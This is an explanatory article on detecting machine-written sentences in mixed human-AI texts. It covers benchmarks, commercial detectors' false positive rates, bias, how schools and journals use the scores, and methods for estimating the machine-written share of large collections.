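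Editing is the hardest kind of shift to study because a document can contain any amount of it. For OpAI-Bench, Bsharat and colleagues used GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-nano or Gemini 2.5 Flash to edit 15,722 human-written documents step by step. The documents are school essays, news articles, government reports and scientific abstracts, each with at least ten sentences. The benchmark has nine versions of each document, from untouched to fully edited, and nearly 280,000 texts in total.

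A program lists a document's sentences in random order and uses the same list for every version. For the version with 15% edited sentences, the model edits the first 15% of the list. For the 25% version, it edits those sentences again along with the next ones on the list, and so on. Every sentence the model edits counts as machine-written, even if the edit is light. The model is prompted to rewrite one sentence at a time, keep all names and numbers, and add no new facts.

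The table lists the five kinds of edit in the order Bsharat and colleagues applied them. It also shows how well two chat models, without training for the task, found the edited sentences in the school essays.

| Version | Latest edit | Sentences edited | F1, Gemini 3 Flash | F1, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0% | | |
| 1 | polish | 15% | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 2 | paraphrase | 25% | 0.46 | 0.29 |
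| 3 | rewrite in another style | 40% | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| 4 | compress | 50% | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| 5 | expand | 60% | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| 6 | rewrite in another style | 75% | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| 7 | paraphrase | 90% | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| 8 | polish | 100% | 0.58 | 0.54 |

Edited sentences become more common down the table, so a detector that caught a constant share of them and wrongly flagged a constant share of human sentences would have a steadily rising F1. The drops at versions 4, 7 and 8 must therefore come from the edits. In the essays, GPT-5.4 missed 56% of the edited sentences after the first style rewrite (version 3) and 77% after the compression that followed.

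Bsharat and colleagues checked this in separate tests, varying only the kind of edit or only the share of edited sentences. Compression was generally harder to detect than paraphrase or expansion at the same share. A plausible reason is that a model can shorten a sentence by deleting words. If it turns "The second experiment took place in a very small room at the back of the school library" into "The second experiment took place in a small room of the library", the label changes to machine-written although every remaining word is the student's. An expanded sentence has to contain new words chosen by the model.

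Bsharat and colleagues also conclude that half-edited documents can be harder to label than either untouched or fully edited ones. The clearest example is Claude Haiku 4.5, which correctly labelled 91% of the sentences in untouched essays, 64% in fully edited ones and 63% in half-edited ones. If its error rates had been constant, it would have scored about 78% on the half-edited essays, midway between the other two scores. On abstracts, the figures were 53%, 72% and 50%, in the same order. The half-edited version is also the compressed one, so some of this dip comes from the kind of edit. A smaller dip remained when the model edited each version directly from the original. GPT-5.4 found half-edited essays easier than fully edited ones, because it missed most edited sentences.

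The untouched documents show how often each detector would flag an honest writer's work as machine-written. None of the detectors in the next table was trained on OpAI-Bench. AdaLoc and GenAI-Sentence are classifiers from earlier research on mixed texts.

| Detector | Essays | Reports | News | Abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.3% | 2.4% | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.9% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 13.9% |
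| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.8% | 3.6% | 8.1% | 46.8% |
| AdaLoc | 14.9% | 5.3% | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| GenAI-Sentence | 48.3% | 79.4% | 68.6% | 75.0% |
| SeqXGPT | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 wrongly flagged about 47% of the human sentences in abstracts, or about five of the eleven sentences in an average abstract. The abstracts come from a collection released in 2021, so chat models can't have written them. The same model flagged only 4% of the sentences in government reports, so a test on reports would not have revealed its high error rate on abstracts. All three chat models ran with little or no reasoning, and they might do better with more.

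A low rate in the table does not always mean that a detector is accurate. SeqXGPT flagged almost no human sentences, but it also flagged at most 2.6% of the sentences in fully edited documents. GenAI-Sentence flagged 80.1% of the sentences in fully edited reports and 79.4% in untouched ones, so its flags barely distinguish the two. Fast-DetectGPT, which classifies whole documents, flagged 42% of untouched government reports and 19% of fully edited ones.

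Bsharat and colleagues then trained several of these detectors on the benchmark's own data, leaving out Qwen3-8B to test them on an unfamiliar generator. Training made the sentence detectors more stable, and GenAI-Sentence and AdaLoc often regained performance on the heavily edited versions. Performance still varied by kind of text and by generator. They report these results only as curves, without the scores, so the size of the loss on Qwen3-8B is hard to state.

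### Lightly polished text

Chat models used as detectors mostly overlooked light polishing, but many purpose-built detectors are too sensitive to it. In *Almost AI, Almost Human* (2025), Saha and Feizi had language models make small improvements to human texts. GLTR, an older tool that measures how predictable each word is, flagged 6.8% of the untouched texts and 40.9% of those with "extremely minor" edits by GPT-4o. It flagged 26.9% of texts even when the edits covered only 1% of each.

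One per cent of a 300-word text is three words, so either many of the texts already scored close to the threshold or the model changed more than the prompt allowed. The share of texts flagged also depended on which model edited them. GLTR flagged 34% of the texts after extremely minor edits by DeepSeek-V3 and 52% after the same request to the much older Llama-2-7B. Two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, flagged 43% and 65% of the texts edited by Llama-2-7B.

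Whether these flags are errors depends on how one labels edited text. The problem also occurs in Arabic and with newer detectors. According to *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4's detection accuracy on Arabic articles fell by almost 50% after LLaMA-3 70B polished them slightly.

A detector may be reacting to polished prose, whether a person or a machine polished it. *Style as a Confound* (2026) compares academic manuscripts with versions revised by professional human editors, and finds that the editing alone can change a detector's output. The study includes no machine-written texts, so it doesn't show whether human editing makes them harder to recognise.

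### Real writing sessions

In all of these benchmarks, a program decided which sentences the model would write or edit. CoAuthor, a dataset from 2022, instead comes from logs of people writing with an assistant based on GPT-3. Its 63 writers produced 1,445 essays, and could ask for suggestions at any point and accept, edit or reject them. In 2024, Zeng and other researchers used the dataset in *Detecting AI-Generated Sentences in Human-AI Collaborative Hybrid Texts*. They labeled sentences as human-written, machine-written, or collaborative if the writer had edited a suggestion.

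The researchers compared two approaches. One classifies each sentence separately. The other divides the essay into segments that seem to have a single author, then gives each segment the most common label among its sentences. As a best case, they also gave the classifier the true boundaries between authors.

The right approach should depend on how long each author writes before the other takes over, so the researchers calculated an average segment length that gives longer segments more weight. The text in which the student pasted sentences 7, 8 and 15 has segments of 6, 2, 6, 1 and 5 sentences, so its average is $(6^2 + 2^2 + 6^2 + 1^2 + 5^2)/20$, or 5.1. The table gives Cohen's kappa for DeBERTa, the best classifier overall.

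| Average segment length | Share of essays | Switches of author per essay | Each sentence separately | True boundaries given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or less | 47% | 13.7 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| 3 to 6 | 28% | 9.9 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| More than 6 | 25% | 4.2 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| All essays | 100% | | 0.40 | 0.52 |

Automatic segmentation made DeBERTa worse overall. It helped slightly only for essays with long segments, where kappa rose from 0.38 to 0.40. When a program misses a boundary, it puts sentences by different authors into one segment, so at least some of them get the wrong label. Missed boundaries were most common in essays with many switches.

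These scores are far below those on artificially spliced texts. The winner of the ALTA contest had a kappa of 0.94 on news articles in which a program had replaced blocks of sentences, and DeBERTa's error rates on familiar *HACo-Det* sentences correspond to a kappa of about 0.93. Even when given the true boundaries, DeBERTa reached a kappa of only 0.52 on CoAuthor, so finding where the writer changes is only part of the difficulty.

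The writers made detection harder by choosing from several suggestions, which probably favoured sentences close to their own style, and by editing some of them. But other differences also affect the comparison. CoAuthor has a third class that is hard to separate from the other two, and its suggestions came from GPT-3, which predates ChatGPT. Text from models without chat training tends to look human to detectors, so a current chat model might be easier to catch in the same setting. However, the researchers split the essays at random, and with only 63 writers, most people in the test set probably also had essays in the training set. DeBERTa would presumably have done worse on writers it had never seen.

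## Using sentence scores in schools, journals and research

Teachers and editors usually see sentence detection as highlighting in a commercial product, next to a percentage for the whole text. Turnitin, whose plagiarism checker many universities already used, added such highlighting in spring 2023. Its *What is AI writing detection?* explains that the software splits a submission into segments and gives each sentence a score between 0 (human-written) and 1 (machine-written). It then averages the scores to estimate how much of the text a model wrote. If five sentences of a 25-sentence essay scored 1 and the rest 0, the estimate would be about 20%.

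According to *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), Pangram also gives each segment of a text a probability, then combines them into a label for the whole text, such as "Mixed" or "Highly Likely AI". GPTZero returns three probabilities for a text: that a person wrote all of it, that a model wrote all of it, and that it is a mixture. *Estimating the Prevalence of Generative AI Use in Medical School Application Essays* points out that GPTZero's human probability isn't the share of the essay that a person wrote. A value of 0.3 means that the writer probably had help from a model, which could have been with a few sentences or most of them.

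### What the makers report

In January 2023, OpenAI released a free classifier for detecting chat-model text. OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) reports that it caught 26% of the machine-written texts in a difficult test set and wrongly flagged 9% of the human ones. At those rates, if 5% of texts were machine-written, only 13% of its flags would be correct. OpenAI called it "very unreliable" below 1,000 characters (roughly 170 words or eight sentences), so it was unsuitable for judging single sentences. The company withdrew it on 20 July 2023 because of its low accuracy.

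Turnitin reports a false positive rate of about 4% for sentences, and Bloomberg's *Do AI Detectors Work?* uses the same term. In *Understanding the false positive rate for sentences of our AI writing detection*, Chechitelli, Turnitin's chief product officer, explains that a highlighted sentence has a 4% chance of being human-written. This corresponds to a precision of 96%. Researchers normally define the false positive rate as the share of human-written sentences that are wrongly highlighted, which could be much lower. For example, if people wrote 90% of all sentences and Turnitin highlighted 10%, the wrong highlights would be 0.4% of all sentences, or 0.44% of the human-written ones.

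Turnitin (2023) also reported that 54% of the wrong highlights were right next to actual machine writing, 26% were two sentences away and 10% were three sentences away. At least nine in ten were therefore in documents that contained machine writing. A student who wrote her whole essay herself runs a smaller risk than the 4% suggests. A student who pasted in a paragraph can expect some of her own sentences around it to be highlighted too.

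After testing the product on 800,000 academic texts written before ChatGPT, the company raised the minimum length from 150 to 300 words. It also changed how it combines scores at the beginning and end of a document, where false positives were more common, and added an asterisk to any estimate below 20% to warn that such scores are less reliable. The student who pasted three sentences into a 20-sentence essay would get an asterisk even with a correct score of 15%.

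Pangram claims far higher accuracy for its current detector, which it says recognises 99.7% of samples from 26 models, including 99.8% for Claude Opus 5 and 99.6% for GPT-5.6. These figures measure recall on whole samples, not false positives or accuracy on single sentences. A vendor's comparisons with its rivals also deserve caution. In Pangram's 2024 report, Emi and Spero found that GPTZero missed 10% of machine texts and that Originality, another rival, wrongly flagged 9% of human ones. Independent researchers later measured much lower rates for both errors, though on different texts and newer versions.

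### How errors add up over an essay

Even a low false positive rate per sentence can produce a flag in many honest essays. If a detector wrongly flags a share $f$ of human-written sentences, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one flag in an essay of $n$ human-written sentences is

$$1 - (1-f)^n$$

If errors are independent, a human-written essay of 25 sentences has a 64% chance of at least one false flag at a false positive rate of 4% per sentence, and a 22% chance at 1%. The 4% rate is an illustration. Turnitin's 4% is a different quantity and cannot be used in this formula. At the 0.44% rate from the example above, the chance would be about 10%.

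In practice, errors tend to cluster by writer. Suppose the average error rate is still 4%, but the rate is 1% for nine writers in ten and 31% for the tenth. The table compares the two cases for essays of 25 sentences that contain no machine writing.

| Assumption | Essays with at least one flag | Essays with five or more flags |
|---|---|---|
| 4% for every writer | 64% | 0.3% |
| 1% for nine in ten writers, 31% for the tenth | 30% | 9% |

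The average is one flag per essay whether flags are independent or clustered. Clustering leaves more students with no flags, but it also defeats the precaution of ignoring essays with only a few flags. A teacher who assumes independence would think five flags almost impossible in an honest essay, but nearly one in ten honest students would have them, and they would be the same students each time.

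The same arithmetic applies to people who submit several texts. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) ran GPTZero and Pangram on college application essays from before ChatGPT. When only the label "AI" counted, both detectors had low false positive rates per essay, but higher rates per applicant because each applicant submits more than one essay. Counting "mixed" labels as well raised the rates considerably. For GPTZero, counting them and accepting less confident verdicts raised the rate per essay about tenfold. The effect of "mixed" labels matters for sentence detection because they mark essays in which a few sentences look machine-written.

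### Independent tests

*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested three commercial detectors and OpenAI's old GPT-2 detector on 1,992 human texts from before 2020. The texts were online reviews, blogs, news articles, excerpts from novels, and résumés. For each human text, GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each wrote a counterpart on the same topic and of about the same length. Roughly 8% of the texts had fewer than 50 words, and these are the study's closest test of single sentences.

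The first two columns of figures in the table use a threshold of 0.5 and average the results over the four generators. The last two combine the short-text genres in proportion to their size.

| Detector | Human texts flagged, all lengths | Machine texts missed, all lengths | Human texts flagged, under 50 words | Machine texts missed, under 50 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.0% | 1.9% | 1.2% | 1.7% |
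| GPTZero | 0.7% | 1.4% | 2.4% | 9.5% |
| OriginalityAI | 0.1% | 18.7% | | |
| OpenAI's GPT-2 detector | 95.0% | 1.1% | 38% | 24% |

OriginalityAI did not score some of the short texts, so Jabarian and Imas left it out of that comparison. The old GPT-2 detector catches nearly every machine text only because it flags nearly all texts, including human ones.

If Pangram and GPTZero did as well on the sentences of an essay as on the short texts, and their errors were independent, 26% and 46% of honest 25-sentence essays, respectively, would have at least one sentence flagged. The real figures could be higher, because a short review is a complete text and may contain more evidence than one sentence from the middle of an argument. Jabarian and Imas also chose, for each genre, the threshold that best separated the human texts from the machine ones, apparently using the test data itself, which a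 user couldn't do. For Pangram, these thresholds ranged from 0.002 for restaurant reviews to 1.0 for novels.

Some of the machine-written short texts were also easier to detect than a student's pasted sentence would be. In one published example, Claude Sonnet 4 declined to write a joke about people with dwarfism and offered other wordplay instead. A refusal like this is obviously a chat model's work. The sample of short news articles was also small. The rates imply that there were only nine per generator, so Pangram's highest miss rate, 22% on news by Claude Opus 4, amounts to two texts.

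Jabarian and Imas propose that institutions set a maximum false positive rate, or "policy cap", and then compare how many machine texts each detector misses under it. With a cap of 0.5%, Pangram caught more than 99% of machine texts. GPTZero could meet this cap only by flagging nothing, because it had given its highest scores to about 14 of the human texts, and no threshold could exclude them and still flag the machine texts. When a program called StealthGPT rewrote machine texts to evade detection, GPTZero missed between 26% and 77% of them, depending on genre and generator, while Pangram missed at most 5%.

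#### Tests from 2026

Epoch AI, a research group, ran the June 2026 versions of the three commercial products on 495 passages by 99 well-known writers, all from before ChatGPT. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none. Originality.ai flagged 19, of which 16 were fiction. Each writer contributed five passages, so if some people's style triggers a detector, the number of writers matters more than the number of passages. Zero errors across 99 writers is compatible with a detector wrongly flagging the work of up to 3% of writers, whereas zero errors in 495 independent passages would suggest an error rate below about 0.6%. Results for students may also differ from those for professional writers.

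All three products caught nearly every machine-written passage when the prompt gave only a topic. They missed 10% to 18% when the model was given five passages by an author and imitated their style, and about a quarter or more of such imitations in scientific writing. Pangram missed 48% of Gemini's scientific imitations, though that figure comes from only 33 passages. The passages were about 500 words long. A student who gives a chat model her earlier essays to imitate would presumably be even harder to catch from a single sentence.

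In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Pangram and GPTZero also produced no false positives on 200 human texts from the RAID benchmark. RAID has been public since 2024, so the companies could have used it to improve their detectors. The two products agree less well on texts of unknown origin. *AI use in American newspapers* ran GPTZero on 500 articles that Pangram had labelled AI and 500 that it had labelled human. GPTZero gave a different label to 108 of the first group and 10 of the second. The comparison can't show which detector was right, but a newspaper that switched from Pangram to GPTZero would clear about a fifth of the articles it had flagged.

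Edited text caused much greater difficulty. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), a language model lightly edited research abstracts from 2013 to 2015. Pangram flagged none of the originals and 64% of the edited versions, and GPTZero flagged 38% of the edited versions. For edited abstracts from 2023 to 2025, the figures were 80% and 49%. Software that disguises machine text reduced detection of fully machine-written abstracts almost to zero. An author who follows a journal's rules and uses a model only for language may therefore be more likely to be flagged than one who has a model write the abstract and then disguises it. Times Higher Education's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’* (2026) reports a similar pattern from 81 essays that the researcher Lucky Atamhenwan submitted to Turnitin, which may overstate light use of a model and understate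 heavy use.

Of the tests on commercial products described here, only the one by Dycke and colleagues scored individual sentences. In its logged writing sessions, GPTZero flagged 18% of the human-written sentences and Pangram flagged 34%. Those rates are many times higher than the rates for whole human texts, probably mainly because the sentences stood among machine-written ones. For hybrid essays, the higher rates are a better guide than the near-zero rates from tests on unmixed texts.

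### Who gets wrongly flagged

*GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known evidence of bias. It tested seven detectors on 91 practice essays for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and on 88 essays by American eighth-graders. The detectors classified almost all the American essays correctly but flagged an average of 61% of the TOEFL essays as machine-written. When ChatGPT rewrote the TOEFL essays with richer vocabulary, the rate fell to about 12%. Liang and colleagues concluded that the detectors penalised limited vocabulary, because common words in common combinations have low perplexity.

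All seven detectors in the study wrongly flagged the same 18 essays. If their errors had been independent, they would have agreed on about three. A teacher who checks a flag with a second detector may therefore believe she has confirmed it, when both detectors are only reacting to the same simple style.

Later work disputes how far the result applies to today's detectors. In the study of graduate admissions essays that Schnell describes, purpose-built detectors did not disadvantage non-native writers. Detectors trained on labelled examples can learn that simple English is often written by humans, which a perplexity threshold can't. But *Designing AI-resilient assessment in higher education* cites an evaluation of 14 tools in which GPTZero and ZeroGPT had false positive rates above 20% on some samples. *Trusting AI to detect AI* finds a bias against science and engineering texts, whose formulaic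 sentences resemble machine writing. Epoch AI's fiction result suggests that novelists can be affected too.

A bias as large as the one in 2023 is therefore unlikely in the best current products. Smaller differences between groups are still plausible. The tests by Jabarian and Imas and by Epoch AI could not have found them because neither sorted its human texts by the writer's first language.

### What a highlighted sentence can justify

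NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026) reports on the ghostwriter Sally McGraw, who sent a writing sample to a prospective client. The client replied that several detectors had flagged it as machine-generated. McGraw had written all of it herself and told the client so, but someone else got the job. The client told NPR that the decision was based on experience and fit. McGraw now avoids em dashes and certain words, and sometimes leaves out commas, to make her writing look more human.

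The science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* received about 1,100 submissions a month in 2021 and twice as many by February 2023, when its editor, Neil Clarke, temporarily stopped accepting them. Clarke doesn't screen manuscripts with detectors, but he thinks some detectors could help overworked editors who check the results.

The main argument for highlighting sentences is that it saves readers time. A teacher with 30 essays of 25 sentences has 750 sentences to check, and highlighting narrows them to a few passages worth discussing. She can ask the student what a passage means, how he arrived at it, and whether he has drafts or a version history. Chechitelli recommends this use, advising instructors "to initiate a conversation, not to draw a conclusion". If a conversation is the only consequence, a wrong flag takes a few minutes of the student's time.

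The conversation is more harmful if the teacher begins it believing that the detector is nearly always right. The student then has to prove that he didn't use a model, and drafts are imperfect proof. Some honest students write in one sitting and have no drafts, and a dishonest student can produce a convincing edit history by slowly retyping a chat model's answer. At a false positive rate of 4% with independent errors, about 19 of 30 honest students would have to explain themselves. One remedy is to ask every student for drafts and a short discussion, and use the highlighting only to choose which passages to discuss.

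The main argument against using sentence scores to accuse someone is that nobody can check the accusation. A plagiarism checker shows the matching source, which the teacher and the student can both read. A sentence detector gives a number, and a person might have written the same words. The University of Kentucky stresses in its guidance that detectors work very differently from similarity checkers, and adds that their accuracy can change in less than a semester as models and products change. Students often can't test the product either. Turnitin declined to let Bloomberg test its detector.

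Defenders of detectors can answer that people also accuse writers on hunches, which are often less reliable. In the study by Russell and colleagues, readers who rarely used chat models wrongly flagged 52% of human articles. Banning detectors doesn't get rid of suspicion, and may leave the judgment to people who are close to guessing. This is a good reason to prefer a strong detector to an inexperienced reader's intuition, but neither is sufficient evidence for a penalty. Epoch AI's false positive rates might justify a serious inquiry into a 500-word passage labelled entirely machine-written, but no comparable evidence exists for one highlighted sentence in a mixed essay.

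Clarke's solution is that submissions "should end in rejection, not an accusation". Editors turn down most manuscripts anyway and don't have to give reasons, so this avoids publicly damaging a writer's reputation. But it also hides mistakes, because a writer silently rejected because of a detector never learns that there was a result to contest. McGraw could contest the result only because her client mentioned it. The Authors Guild, which represents writers, warned in May 2026 that an author can lose a contract over a false positive and that detectors have created an atmosphere like that of "witch hunts".

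Some universities have decided that false positives do too much harm. Vanderbilt University turned off Turnitin's detector in August 2023. It had submitted 75,000 papers to Turnitin in 2022, so a document false positive rate of even 1% would have meant about 750 wrongly flagged papers. This assumes that people wrote nearly all of the papers, which was reasonable for 2022 but is less so now. Journals face a different problem because publishers usually permit language polishing. If a detector flags 64% to 80% of lightly edited abstracts, most of its flags may be for permitted editing. A journal that wants to use flags would have to ask authors how they used a model and compare their answers with the flagged passages.

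### Estimating the share in a collection

Some questions can be answered without judging individual sentences. For example, conference organisers may want to know how much of their peer reviews chat models now write, regardless of which reviewers use them. One way to estimate this is to count a detector's flags. Turnitin reported that 9.6% of the 38.5 million submissions it had checked by mid-May 2023 had more than 20% AI writing, a figure that includes work in which teachers had allowed it. The detector's errors affect these counts, which are useless when the detector is as poor as Fast-DetectGPT and RADAR were on academic papers.

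Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024) described a more accurate method in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*. It treats a collection as a mixture of human and machine sentences and looks for the proportions that best explain its vocabulary. A version with one word shows the idea. Suppose "commendable" occurs in 2% of human sentences and 10% of machine-written ones, and 3.2% of the sentences in a collection contain it. If $\alpha$ is the machine-written share, then

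$$0.02\,(1-\alpha) + 0.10\,\alpha = 0.032$$

and $\alpha$ is 15%. This says little about any one sentence. Only 0.15 × 0.10 / 0.032, or 47%, of the sentences with "commendable" are machine-written, so flagging them all would be wrong more often than right.

The full method uses many words at once. Let $P(x)$ be the probability of sentence $x$ in human writing and $Q(x)$ its probability in machine writing. The estimate is the value of $\alpha$ that makes the whole collection of $n$ sentences most probable:

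$$\hat{\alpha} = \arg\max_{\alpha}\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln\Big((1-\alpha)\,P(x_i) + \alpha\,Q(x_i)\Big)$$

Liang and colleagues calculate $P(x)$ by multiplying together one probability for each word in the vocabulary. If the sentence $x$ contains the word, they use the probability that it occurs in a human-written sentence, and otherwise the probability that it doesn't. They calculate $Q(x)$ the same way for machine-written sentences. They estimated the human probabilities from reviews written before ChatGPT, and the machine probabilities from reviews that GPT-4 wrote of papers from the same conferences. For peer reviews, they counted only adjectives.

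Researchers tested a method for estimating the share of sentences in peer reviews that a model had written or substantially changed. On mixtures of older human reviews and generated ones in known proportions, the estimates were off by less than 2.4 percentage points. When the researchers applied the method to reviews at four conferences on AI and language technology, the estimated share was 6.5% at CoRL 2023, 9.1% at NeurIPS 2023, 10.6% at ICLR 2024 and 16.9% at EMNLP 2023. They found no clear increase in the share for the *Nature* family of journals. The share was higher in reviews that arrived within three days of the deadline, which suggests that some reviewers used a model because they were short of time, though the data can't confirm this.

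*Mapping the Increasing Use of LLMs in Scientific Papers* (2024), by the same group, applied the method to papers, with validation errors below 3.5 percentage points. By February 2024, the estimate for computer science abstracts had reached 17.5%, compared with at most 6.3% in mathematics and the *Nature* journals. An updated version, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025, covers about 1.1 million papers and preprints up to September 2024 and estimates 22% for computer science.

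The method is accurate only for large collections. With 10,000 sentences, the one-word estimate of 15% would have a standard error of about two percentage points. In an essay of 25 sentences, the estimate would be 0% if "commendable" didn't occur, 25% if it occurred in one sentence and 75% if it occurred in two. Basing the estimate on more words reduces this noise but doesn't remove it, so the method can't replace a detector for judging one student.

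Its estimates also depend on the two reference collections. If researchers write new papers with a model whose characteristic words differ from GPT-4's, or delete the words that readers associate with chat models, the estimate will be too low. If people pick up those words from the machine-written text they read, it will be too high. Human vocabulary also changes for unrelated reasons. In the experiment by Ren and colleagues, this drift misled a collection-level method that used ten-year-old reference texts. Liang and colleagues had much less drift because their reference texts were only a year or two older than the texts they measured. Anyone repeating the estimate in 2026 has to compare new papers with human text that is at least four years old, and should test the method on later text known to be human-written before trusting a small change.
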